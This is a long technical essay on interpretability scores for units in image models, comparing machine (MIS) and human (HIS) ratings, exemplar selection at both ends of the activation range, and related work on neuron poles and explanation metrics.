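| Participants | 85.6% |
| Program using the vision model's numbers | over 97% |

The participants made about five times as many mistakes as the program, even after Dreyer and colleagues excluded results with an accuracy below 55% and results in which the participant's confidence didn't fall as the sets became more alike. This left 59 of 108 results. The participants also had an incentive to be accurate, since they earned a bonus on top of the base payment of 2 dollars: 1 dollar for an accuracy above 75% and 1.50 dollars for one above 85%. Dreyer and colleagues caution that Mechanical Turk workers often hurry through studies to earn more per hour, so these results don't represent the best that people can do.

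The task was probably easier for a program than IMI's, because two random units from a late layer often respond to unrelated kinds of object, and cropping had already removed much of the background. IMI includes units from almost every depth of a network, and its images are uncropped. We therefore can't assume that the 97% applies to the four overrated units, but it makes it plausible that the program found something in their images that people missed.

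Dreyer and colleagues also tried to identify the tasks in which fewer than 65% of participants chose correctly. Participants' own ratings of confidence and similarity predicted these tasks better than the similarity the program calculated. The program solved the task better than people did, but it wasn't especially good at predicting where they would fail. MIS makes that kind of prediction by treating the program's confidence as an estimate of human success.

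Whether people find a set of pictures clear is a matter of opinion, so there is no correct answer apart from their judgements, whatever a program calculates. In a third study, participants chose the clearer of two sets of exemplars and rated how easily they could see the common theme of a single set. Dreyer and colleagues compared these answers with the average similarity among the exemplars, using 74 of 90 results. Across the studies, the correlations between the computed measures and human judgements were above 0.74.

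Which rating is wrong therefore depends on what the score is for. HIS is the right standard if researchers want to know whether people can understand a unit from its exemplars, and by that standard the MIS is too high for the four overrated units. But a high MIS may be correct even when HIS is low if the goal is to measure whether the exemplars contain enough information to predict the unit.

### Telling the explanations apart

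Several of the possible causes predict different results in experiments that would be cheap to run.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the human answers | Collect new answers to the same tasks | HIS moves towards MIS |
| Small but steady lead | Count the program's correct choices | Nearly all correct despite a low MIS |
| Several themes | Compare each query image with its best match or nearest group | The unit rises in the ranking |
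| Small detail | Crop all the images to the relevant area | The unit rises in the ranking |
| Likeness in colour | Turn all the images grey | The unit falls in the ranking |
| Clue that people overlook | Let people practise on one unit and show them the correct answers | People improve |

The ranking matters more than the score, because using the best match or cropping will change most units' scores, and researchers would have to fit the constant again. A proposed cause is convincing only if the mismatched units move more in the ranking than the others do.

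Counting the program's correct choices needs no new data, but it can't separate every pair of causes. A small detail in one spot and a texture that covers the whole image could both produce a small, steady lead, and the program would then be right in nearly all tasks either way. Cropping the images would distinguish them, since it should enlarge the lead for the detail but not for the texture.

For the overrated units, the practice experiment would be the most informative. No worker in IMI saw the same unit twice, so nobody could learn an unfamiliar pattern. If people start near 0.6 on one of these units and reach 0.9 after 20 tasks with feedback, the exemplars contain a clue that people can learn but don't notice at first. If they stay at 0.6 while the program continues to choose correctly, people probably can't see or can't use the clue.

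IMI also contains a confidence rating and a reaction time for every answer. Slow, unsure answers to an overrated unit would suggest that people looked for a pattern and didn't find one. Confident wrong answers would suggest that they probably found a pattern unrelated to the unit.

All these checks would be more reliable on the full set of 767 units than on the eight published ones, because someone who looks at enough properties of only eight units will find one that fits by coincidence. Researchers could use the full set to test whether the gap between HIS and MIS grows with the number of themes, the size of the detail or the steadiness of the lead. They could then use the eight units as examples of whichever cause the results support.

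## Units whose top images agree and whose bottom images do not

A unit can score well in the two-choice task even if the images at one end of its range have nothing in common. The lead in the MIS formula is the similarity within the two ends of the range, s(q⁺, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻), minus the similarity across them, s(q⁺, E⁻) + s(q⁻, E⁺). Suppose again that related images have a similarity of 0.60 and unrelated ones 0.25.

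| Images that resemble each other | Within the ends | Across the ends | Lead | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom, each with its own theme | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Top only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Bottom only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Both ends, but only half as strongly | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top and bottom, with the same theme | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

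Three quite different units all score 0.90, so the score doesn't distinguish them. A unit with no pattern at one end could still score close to the average for the best models. The similarities in the table are invented, and the real share of such units is unknown.

The last row shows the opposite problem. If a unit's top images all show dogs facing left and its bottom images all show dogs facing right, DreamSim's similarity scores may barely differ between the two sets. The unit's interpretability score then drops to chance, even though both sets have an obvious theme.

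### People can use either end

HIS has the same ambiguity, because a participant who sees the pattern in either the top or the bottom images can answer correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues worded the IMI task so that participants only had to judge which pictures fit together and didn't need to know anything about units or activations.

A simple model shows how little the human score reveals about the two ends. Suppose a person recognises the pattern at an end with probability r, answers correctly after recognising at least one pattern, and otherwise guesses. The expected HIS is then:

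one end has a pattern: (1 + r)/2

both ends have a pattern: 1 − (1 − r)²/2

An HIS of 0.80, about the average in IMI, could mean that there is one pattern and 60% of people recognise it, or that there are two patterns and only 37% of people recognise each. When the patterns are obvious, r is close to 1 and both formulas give nearly 1.0, so HIS does not show even the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 that MIS would show.

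A unit with a pattern at only one end can score high on both MIS and HIS, so the close correlation between the two scores does not help identify such units.

It is unclear how much people rely on the bottom images. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues did much better with nine top and nine bottom photographs than with a single top one, but the extra top photographs may account for part of the improvement.

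### What the bottom exemplars are

If researchers record a unit's activation before the *ReLU*, the step that replaces negative values with zero, the bottom exemplars are as extreme as the top ones, and it makes sense to ask what they have in common. If they record it afterwards, many images may tie at zero. The IMI procedure needs 200 images for the low end, and all 200 can be ties if a unit is exactly zero on 0.016% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images.

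The choice among tied images then depends on the sorting program. If it picks them at random, the bottom exemplars are an arbitrary sample of pictures that don't activate the unit. The "top only" row of the table covers this case, and its MIS is at most 0.90 for these similarities.

A program that keeps tied images in file order could give worse results. ImageNet's files are usually stored by class, beginning with 1,300 photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish. A unit that outputs zero on most of these photographs would get 200 tench as its bottom images. The low query image would then be easy to match, both for people and for DreamSim. The MIS could rise to 0.99, and a viewer might conclude that fish suppress the unit. Nothing published suggests that this happened in IMI, but anyone who ranks activations after a ReLU should shuffle the images first.

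Averaging makes ties rarer in convolutional networks. A channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position in the image, and early layers have thousands of positions. Ties are more likely in late layers, which have few positions and tend to respond to specific objects.

Zimmermann and colleagues removed units whose activation varies by less than 10⁻⁸ over the whole ImageNet training set. Such units are rare in most networks. Of the 835 models, 256 have none, and only 22 have more than 5%. But the filter removes only units that are nearly constant across all images, so it keeps a unit that is zero on 99% of images and active on the rest.

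### Which kind of layer IMI contains

Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of blocks with *skip connections*, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. They treated GoogLeNet and the vision transformers separately. They don't state for each layer whether they recorded values before or after a ReLU, but the networks' standard designs show which it was in most cases.

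| Layer | Position | Bottom exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Before any ReLU | Strongly negative |
| Normalization | Before any ReLU | Strongly negative |
| Output of a ResNet block | After a ReLU | At or near zero, possibly tied |
| Output of a ConvNeXt block | No ReLU | Strongly negative |
| Last layers of a GoogLeNet block | Probably before the ReLU | Probably strongly negative |
| Feedforward layers of a vision transformer | Linear output | Strongly negative |

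The GoogLeNet entry rests on two hints that the activations were recorded before the ReLU. For a plot of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units, Zimmermann and colleagues rescaled the activations to lie between −1 and 1, and they describe a single peak that tapers off smoothly. After a ReLU there would be no negative values, and probably a spike at zero. They also counted how many values in a convolutional channel are zero or below and explained that a ReLU would turn these into zeros, which would be an odd explanation if the ReLU had already been applied.

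The second hint comes from a test of whether selective units are easier to understand. For each convolutional unit, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the share of images on which the whole channel is zero or negative, which is also the share that would tie at zero after a ReLU. This share had no strong relation to HIS. The result doesn't rule out problems from ties, because most of the units were probably recorded before the ReLU, where there are no ties.

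Both kinds of unit can come from the same network. In a later experiment with sparse autoencoders, Zimmermann and colleagues used a GoogLeNet layer with 224 channels. They reported that only about 75 of its values are non-zero at a time, so they must have recorded the layer after the ReLU.

This affects comparisons between units and SAE features. An SAE feature is zero most of the time, so its bottom exemplars are often arbitrary and its score has to come from its top images. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained SAEs on a ResNet-50 convolution layer, where both top and bottom images can contribute to a unit's score. The average MIS was 0.854 for the original units and up to 0.922 for the SAE features. If bottom images added little to the features' scores, the features' top images must agree considerably better than the difference of 0.07 suggests.

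### Which end reaches the next layer

The images with strongly negative activations may share a real pattern that makes no difference to the network. In a ResNet, a convolution's output usually passes through a normalization layer and then a ReLU. If the normalization multiplies the channel by a positive constant, the ReLU turns most of the strongly negative values into zeros, as it does the values for many unremarkable images. A unit could then have an MIS of 0.90 because of a pattern that doesn't reach the next layer.

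If the constant is negative, the order of the images reverses, and the ReLU discards most of what made the top exemplars extreme. The unit's bottom exemplars then better explain what it passes on.

In DenseNet-201, the source of five of the eight published mismatches, every later layer in a block normalizes the same channel with its own constants, so one layer may pass on the channel's high activations while another passes on its low ones. In ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, blocks add their output to a running total without a ReLU, so both high and low activations reach the layers that follow.

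To explain what a unit does in the network, a researcher therefore has to check what comes after it. Neither MIS nor HIS includes this information.

### Judging a unit by its top images alone

Many explanations show only a unit's top images. Suppose the top images for a unit in a vision transformer are dog faces, and the bottom images have no visible theme. A rater who sees only the top images will call the unit coherent and label it "dog faces". That label correctly describes the strongest positive activations. But an activation of −5 changes the running total as much as one of +5, and the rater does not know which images produce the strong negative activations.

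The bottom set could also have a theme of its own, such as printed text. A rater who saw both sets would describe the unit as "dog faces against text", while a rater who saw only the top set would give the same label and high rating as before. A rating based on the top set alone would therefore be the same for a unit with one theme, a unit with two opposed themes, and a unit that is half unexplained.

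Generated images have this limitation too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, produce pictures that strongly activate features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) is the feature's activation on it, their method draws images from a reweighted distribution:

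q(x) = p(x) × exp(β s(x))/Z, with β ≥ 0

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the method yields ordinary images, and a larger β favours stronger activations but makes the images somewhat less natural. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, produces the images.

Because β is never negative, the pictures represent only the high end. If people rated how clear a theme the pictures showed, hiding which method had made each one would stop the raters from favouring one method, but they would still have no information about the low end.

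Leaving out the low end loses little for the features that Zhou and colleagues study. These features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and are normally zero on most inputs, so they have no negative end to explain. For a unit that takes both positive and negative values, the same practice would leave out half the range. A negative β in the same formula would produce pictures of the low end for such units.

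Zhou and colleagues prefer reweighting to picking a dataset's top images because a sharp cutoff tends to fill the set with images that barely pass it. A slightly different cutoff can then change the explanation. They compared the two approaches on artificial two-dimensional data by raising the target activation slightly and measuring how far the distribution moved, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At the highest target they tried, the distribution moved by 0.035 with a cutoff and by 0.019 with reweighting. Ties at zero are a more extreme case of the same problem because the selection can change completely even when the cutoff stays the same.

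### One job for each sign

Research on language models offers the best evidence for explaining a neuron's most and least activating examples separately. In many of these models, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. The first acts as a gate, either open or nearly closed, and the second can be positive or negative. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and no ReLU removes the negative values afterwards.

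According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the running total that later layers read. An activation of 3 adds 3w and an activation of −3 subtracts 3w, so positive and negative activations push the model's output in opposite directions.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, helps the model produce the name "John" through negative activations. It does this in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. Someone who read only the texts with the highest activations would see neither context.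 An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

This result covers only what a neuron does "at once." A neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative never promotes both for the same word, so it would pass the test despite having two functions. The result is consistent with each sign having a single meaning, but doesn't test that directly.

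A direct estimate comes from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counted *neuron poles*, treating each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate thing to explain. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, the estimate was:

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
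- about 2% to 4% are not yet understood

These percentages describe individual poles rather than whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Most of those would still have two jobs in total, so a rater who saw examples of both signs mixed together could reasonably call them polysemantic.

Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and notes that the share depends on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so lowering the minimum gives it several related functions instead of one. In smaller samples that considered only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, which is an easier standard to meet than having a single function.

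The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Neurons had most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, so explaining only the top end would miss one of the two regions where they matter most. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

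How far this extends to other models is in dispute. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each word to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. That 7.8% excludes a group of neurons that is always on, and with the group included, their model needs 12% to 18%, depending on how one ranks the neurons. So in many models moderate activations matter too, and examples from the two extremes leave them out.

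That test concerns how many neurons matter, not how many functions each one has. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to check the 90% estimate. Until someone outside Goodfire has labelled a random sample of poles, the case for separating the signs rests more on the arithmetic of w and −w than on the percentage. The arithmetic also holds for image-model units whose negative values reach later layers, but it is not known whether their poles are equally coherent.

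### Scoring each end against random images

The ambiguity in MIS would disappear if researchers compared each end with random images instead of with the other end. Let q⁰ be a random query image and E⁰ a set of nine random images. The lead for the top end is then:

top lead = s(q⁺, E⁺) + s(q⁰, E⁰) − s(q⁺, E⁰) − s(q⁰, E⁺)

The bottom lead has the same formula, with q⁻ and E⁻ in place of q⁺ and E⁺. Applying the sigmoid to each lead gives two scores.

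| Images that resemble each other | MIS | Top score | Bottom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom, each with its own theme | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Bottom only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both ends, but only half as strongly | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top and bottom, with the same theme | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The three units with an MIS of 0.90 now have different scores. The first and last rows have the same pair of scores, so the original MIS is still worth reporting beside them. On average, the three leads are related by:

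original lead = top lead + bottom lead − 2 × overlap

The overlap is how much more the top and bottom images resemble each other than expected from their resemblance to random images. It is zero in the first row and 0.35 in the last. It can be negative, for instance if one set of images is very bright and the other very dark.

Researchers could get a rough version from the similarities they already have by splitting the original lead into s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺) for the top and s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻) for the bottom. In the "top only" row, these are 0.35 and 0. The split still compares each end with the other, so both parts are zero when the ends have the same theme.

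The full version would take little more computing time. Zimmermann and colleagues note that DreamSim has to process each image only once, and comparing two images then only requires looking up two stored lists. Most of the computing time is spent running the dataset through the network, which is necessary anyway and takes less than an hour per model on average. The constant 0.16 would need to be refitted, because they chose it for a task in which both the top and bottom images can contribute.

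For units recorded after a ReLU, the bottom score can also help detect bottom images that were not chosen at random. If the bottom images are a random selection of zeros, and the unit is zero on most images, the score should be close to 0.50. A score of 0.90 would suggest that the sorting program had picked zeros in file order, filling the set with similar images, such as tench. Publishing the share of images on which a unit is exactly zero would make such cases easy to spot.

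People could do the same two tasks. At the earlier rate of 12 cents an answer, 30 answers for each end of all 767 IMI units would cost about $5,500. Thirty answers are too few to rank similar units, but they are easily enough to tell a true score of 0.90 from guessing, and so to find out whether people recognise a pattern at that end.

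## Units that people understand at the extremes and misjudge just below them

A unit with a clear theme at each end of its range may still respond to something else in between. HIS can't measure this, because raters see only the 200 photographs at either end.

### The same exemplars with weaker query images

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-choice task for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images to find out how far people's understanding extends. The exemplars still came from the very ends of the ranking. The high query image came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the low one presumably came from the matching percentile at the other end.

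| Difficulty | High query image | Approximate rank among 1.28 million images | Standard deviations above average, for a bell-shaped distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Extreme | 190 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 | 2.3 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 | 1.6 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 | 1.0 |

The activation drops by about a third from easy to medium tasks. But the two query images in a medium task are still almost five standard deviations apart, so someone who knew what the unit responds to should have little trouble choosing between them.

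Accuracy fell sharply at the first step and kept falling as the task became harder. Zimmermann and colleagues report the averages in a graph, not as numbers. They also compared 14 average human scores with MIS, on a scale labelled from 0.6 to 0.9. If those scores include the harder tasks, people probably still did better than guessing. Nine models at the easy level and two at each of the medium and hard levels account for 13 of the 14 scores, so the researchers may have tested the 85th percentile on only one model.

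When the exemplars were synthetic images, accuracy was fairly low even in the easy task and close to chance at the 99th percentile. Each synthetic image had to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, so these images are even further from the 99th percentile than the photographic exemplars.

Synthetic images that maximize a unit's output may also be processed differently from photographs in the layers before that unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how GoogLeNet processes photographs of a class and synthetic images that maximize the output for that class. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the two kinds of image produced activations about as different as those from photographs of unrelated classes.

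Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in the experiment were the same at every difficulty level, which slightly weakens the comparison between levels. The decline looks much the same for those 63 alone.

Almost every unit's score fell as the task got harder, and the size of the drop wasn't strongly correlated with the unit's score on the easy task. For example, if two units score 0.95 and 0.75 at the extremes, and such units lose 0.20 on average, the first will probably still score higher at the 99th percentile, but its high score gives little indication of whether it will lose 0.05 or 0.35.

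Some of this variation is chance. With about 30 answers at each level, a drop from 0.80 to 0.65 has a standard error of 0.11, so a unit that truly loses 0.15 could easily appear to lose nothing, or twice as much. The fall in the averages is therefore much better established than the ranking of individual units by the size of their drop.

### Whether one smooth peak means one cause

Zimmermann and colleagues argued that the harder tasks are fair because the histogram of a unit's activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so the weaker query images should belong to the same kind of behaviour as the extreme ones. If the histogram had a separate small peak at the far end, produced by a different kind of behaviour, exemplars from that peak would have little to do with query images from outside it, and nobody could be expected to match them.

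Their evidence is the plot of 15 units from GoogLeNet, which isn't one of the two models in the experiment. Even if every unit in ResNet-50 had a histogram with a single peak, that wouldn't prove a single cause.

Consider a unit whose activations over ImageNet follow a bell curve, except on the roughly 1,300 photographs of one class of cat. On those, the activations follow a bell curve of the same width, but its centre is four standard deviations higher. The cats make up only 0.1% of the dataset, so they merely thicken the tail of the histogram, which still has one peak and falls steadily on both sides. The share of cats nevertheless changes enormously along the range:

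- Among the 200 most activating images, all or all but one are cats.
- Near the 99th percentile, about one image in 240 is a cat.

A person who sees nine cats as top exemplars would correctly conclude that cats activate the unit most. In the medium task, though, the high query image would almost never contain a cat, and its activation would come from something the exemplars don't show. The smooth histogram rules out a large, clearly separate group of images, but not one as small as 200 out of 1.28 million.

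If the extreme images do have a different cause, the harder task is unfair to the participants, because the pictures they learn from don't contain the pattern they are tested on. The task is still a fair test of the exemplars, because researchers usually present them as an explanation of the unit rather than of 0.02% of the dataset. An explanation of the unit that fails at the 99th percentile is incomplete.

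Accuracy could also fall even if the unit still responds to the same feature. A unit that responds to feathers might have close-ups of plumage as its top exemplars and a distant bird at the 99th percentile. The explanation "feathers" would still be correct, but the participant might overlook the bird. Alternatively, the weaker images might have no common theme because their activations are the sum of many small contributions, such as a bit of texture in one corner and a suitable colour in another.

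Researchers could separate these cases by changing the exemplars as well. They could show participants nine pictures from around the 99th percentile and nine from around the 1st, with query images from the same two ranges. If accuracy recovered, the weaker images would have a recognisable theme of their own, which researchers could compare with the theme of the extreme images. If accuracy stayed low, they could then crop every picture to the area that activates the unit. Cropping should help with the distant bird, but not with activations that have no common theme.

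### The machine score at the 2nd and 98th percentiles

A program can repeat such tests on every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues recalculated the average MIS of all 835 models with query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles instead of the extremes. They did this to show that the method extends to a harder task, and they didn't compare the results with human answers at those percentiles. The new scores are therefore predictions of how people would do, which nobody has checked for single units at this level of difficulty.

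Used this way, MIS measures how far the exemplars' theme extends down the range. For example, a unit could have a theme only at the top of the range, with the same similarities as before (0.60 for related images and 0.25 for unrelated ones).

| High query images that show the theme | MIS |
|---|---|
| All | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.70 |
| None | 0.50 |

The cat unit would score about 0.90 at the extremes and 0.50 at the 98th percentile. A unit whose theme fades more gradually might score the same at the extremes but 0.70 at the 98th percentile. Reporting MIS at several percentiles would show this difference with little extra work.

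However, the score may fall faster than people's accuracy. In images that activate the unit less, the pattern it responds to probably tends to be fainter or smaller, so a person who knows to look for feathers may find a distant bird even when DreamSim's comparison mostly reflects the sky. A low MIS at the 98th percentile would then be partly due to DreamSim's limitations, and researchers would need human answers at the same percentile before attributing it to the unit.

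### A bias that appears in the middle of the range

Images with less extreme activations can also reveal something the top exemplars leave out. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) studied the output units of image classifiers. Each output unit computes the score for one class, so researchers know what it is supposed to respond to and can look for anything else that affects it.

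They began with artificial pictures of a single white square, oval or heart on a black background, and trained a network to name the shape. Position was a partial clue in the training pictures, because about 60% of the time squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six pictures that scored highest for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left.

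Six random pictures from around where the score changes from positive to negative included three other shapes, all on the left, and some squares that weren't on the left. This suggests that being on the left raises the score for "square", which nobody could have guessed from the top six.

O'Mahony and colleagues then studied a ResNet-50 trained to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The 162,770 photographs in the training set are very unevenly distributed.

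| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blonde | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blonde | 22,880 | 1,387 |

A network can do well on these photographs by treating feminine features as evidence of blonde hair. The top exemplars could hardly reveal this, because about 94% of the blonde people are women, and nine blonde people chosen at random would all be women 59% of the time. We would therefore expect to see nine blonde women whether the unit responds only to hair or also to faces.

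The method for finding the bias had several steps:

1. For each of the two classes, O'Mahony and colleagues took the 2,000 photographs with scores closest to zero. Without duplicates, this left 3,839.
2. They asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each person was blonde, and removed the 1,679 photographs for which its answer contradicted the label.
3. They sorted the remaining 2,160 into three groups with a clustering algorithm, using the numbers from the network's second-to-last layer.
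4. They looked at 50 photographs from each group.

One group contained images with odd lighting and other unusual features, and another contained women with hair between blonde and brown. Both kinds of image are hard to classify. The third group contained clearly blonde men and women with short or tied-back hair or a larger chin. These images should have been easy to classify, so O'Mahony and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to associate blonde hair with feminine features.

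They retrained only the last layer, using photographs from the third group and randomly chosen training photographs. Accuracy on the classifier's worst group rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On a second dataset, where the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a land bird or water bird, accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%, and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

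The improvement is good evidence that the middle images contained useful information about the bias. When O'Mahony and colleagues skipped the first step and clustered the whole CelebA training set, none of the groups revealed the bias. However, that compares the middle images with all images, not with the top ones. Only the test with artificial shapes compared top and middle images directly, and it used six of each.

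For an output unit, a score near zero also means that the classifier is uncertain, so errors are concentrated there. The 3,839 photographs were 2.4% of the training set but included 55% of the network's errors on it. For a unit inside the network, an activation near zero or near the average has no such meaning, and a researcher wouldn't know in advance which part of the range to search. O'Mahony and colleagues leave units inside the network to future work.

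### What a maximum leaves open

No method of reading the exemplars could remove this problem entirely, because the inputs that maximize a function don't determine its values elsewhere. Suppose there are two functions of x, where x is between 0 and 1. The first is x itself, and the second stays close to zero until x reaches 0.95, then climbs steeply to 1. Both are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so someone who sees only those two points can't tell the functions apart. But at x = 0.9, the first is 0.9 and the second is almost zero.

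Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on an image x, and let f_max and f_min be its highest and lowest values. A viewer is given these two values and the images that produce them, and may use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image.

One possible rule ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between f_max and f_min. It can never be wrong by more than half the range:

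largest possible error = (f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem is that for any rule and any unit, there is a unit with the same two extreme images and the same two values on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error. A second theorem is that, unless the unit is constant, the extremes can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether f(x) is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

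The guarantee becomes possible under much stronger assumptions, for instance if f is a straight-line function of a single number, or if the viewer knows a low enough limit on how fast f can change between similar images. Viewers have no such assurances about units in image models. Knowing that f is a neural network, or that it only rises (or only falls) as the pixels get brighter, doesn't help.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it covers the worst case. The failure can occur on a single input, and the inputs include every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. Predictions from extreme images could still usually be right, as they are in the easy task, where people choose correctly about 80% of the time. The theorem doesn't address how often the extremes mislead people about ordinary photographs, but the difficulty experiment does.

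The proof also assumes one image at each end, whereas participants see nine. Geirhos and colleagues argue that it extends to sets of top dataset images, since two simple functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly nearby. They sketch this extension but don't fully prove it.

They also describe how someone could deliberately build a misleading unit by adding a component that takes effect only above the 95th percentile of natural activations. The unit would behave normally on almost all photographs, but its top exemplars would show whatever the builder chose.

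### Explanations that cover the whole range

The obvious remedy is to choose examples from the whole range of activations, or at least to test explanations across it. Research from 2025 strongly supports broader testing, but the evidence for choosing broader examples is weaker.

Many studies ask people how well a written explanation fits a unit's top images. *Beyond Top Activations* points out that this measures only *recall*, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the explanation. If a unit responds only to dogs, the explanation "animals" has perfect recall, although most animals don't activate the unit. The paper therefore measures the correlation between explanation and activation across all inputs.

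*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the measures used to score explanations. A good measure should give a lower score when an explanation becomes too narrow because some of its labels are missing, and also when it becomes too broad because of extra labels. For units in the final layer of a vision transformer, recall passed the missing-labels test at least 97% of the time and the extra-labels test 0% of the time. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of cases in which the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number in which at least one of these is true. It passed both tests more than 95% of the time. A vague explanation of a unit's top images can therefore get an excellent recall score but not an excellent IoU score.

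It is harder to establish whether explanations improve when they are written from a wider range of examples. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares explanations written from five of a unit's top 20 samples with ones written from five samples chosen at random from 23,000 image-text pairs. It scores each explanation by how closely the activations simulated from it match the real ones.

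| Type of neuron | Explained from top samples | Explained from random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

Top samples did better for all three types, but the test was biased toward them because the five samples used for scoring also came from the top 20. We therefore can't tell from this result which explanations would better predict the unit on the other 22,980 pairs. Five random samples also cover the activation range poorly, since most will fall in the crowded middle, where a selective unit activates very little. Taking one sample from each of several activation bands would cover the range better.

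Another approach is to write a separate explanation for each activation range. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) divides a unit's activations into ranges and searches for the combination of concepts that best matches each one. Its explanations scored better than those of competing methods in every range except the lowest, where they scored slightly worse. But the explanations for the lowest range had little content. In some cases one method produced "building" where another produced "person", and the study treats such differences as insignificant.

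This suggests that some parts of the range have no explanation to find. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses a slower algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best-scoring combination of concepts within its limits. The paper generally advises against running the algorithm on ranges where the IoU is below 0.04. It suggests that scores this low may occur because the range is unspecialised, so an activation there carries little information, or because the search lacks the right concepts or settings. If the range is unspecialised, adding weakly activating examples to the exemplars would only make the explanation more confusing.

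These results don't settle whether nine images spread over the activation range would explain a unit better than nine from the top. Each weaker image would replace a strong one, so the explanation might become more accurate in the middle of the range but less clear at the top. A fair comparison would use the same number of images for both explanations, test each on new images from every activation band, and score the bands separately. An average over randomly chosen images would mostly reflect the middle of the range, where most images fall, and testing only on top images would again favour the top nine.

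## Untrained networks with high interpretability scores

A unit's top exemplars can share an obvious theme even if the network is untrained. An untrained network's weights are random, but each unit still computes a number for every image, so researchers can rank the images, choose exemplars and calculate MIS as they would for a trained network.

### A ResNet-50 before and during training

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and calculated its average MIS before training and after every epoch. The average was above chance even before training, when the exemplars suggested that the units depended heavily on colour.

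After one epoch, the average MIS had risen to about 0.93, higher than that of any of the 835 finished models, whose averages lie between 0.80 and 0.91. Over the remaining 99 epochs, MIS fell while accuracy rose. Accuracy and average MIS are also negatively correlated across the finished models, at about −0.5.

Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that a new network improves fastest by learning simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, which are weak clues to the class. Blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. People can easily recognise what such units respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that more complex detectors replace these units later in training, and that their exemplars are harder to interpret.

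As evidence, Zimmermann and colleagues show the exemplars of five units (the caption says four) after the first and last training epochs. Three come from a single layer in the last stage of the network. The early exemplars share easily recognised visual features, and the late ones have less clear themes. But the researchers picked these units from among those whose MIS fell most, so the pictures can't show that the change is typical.

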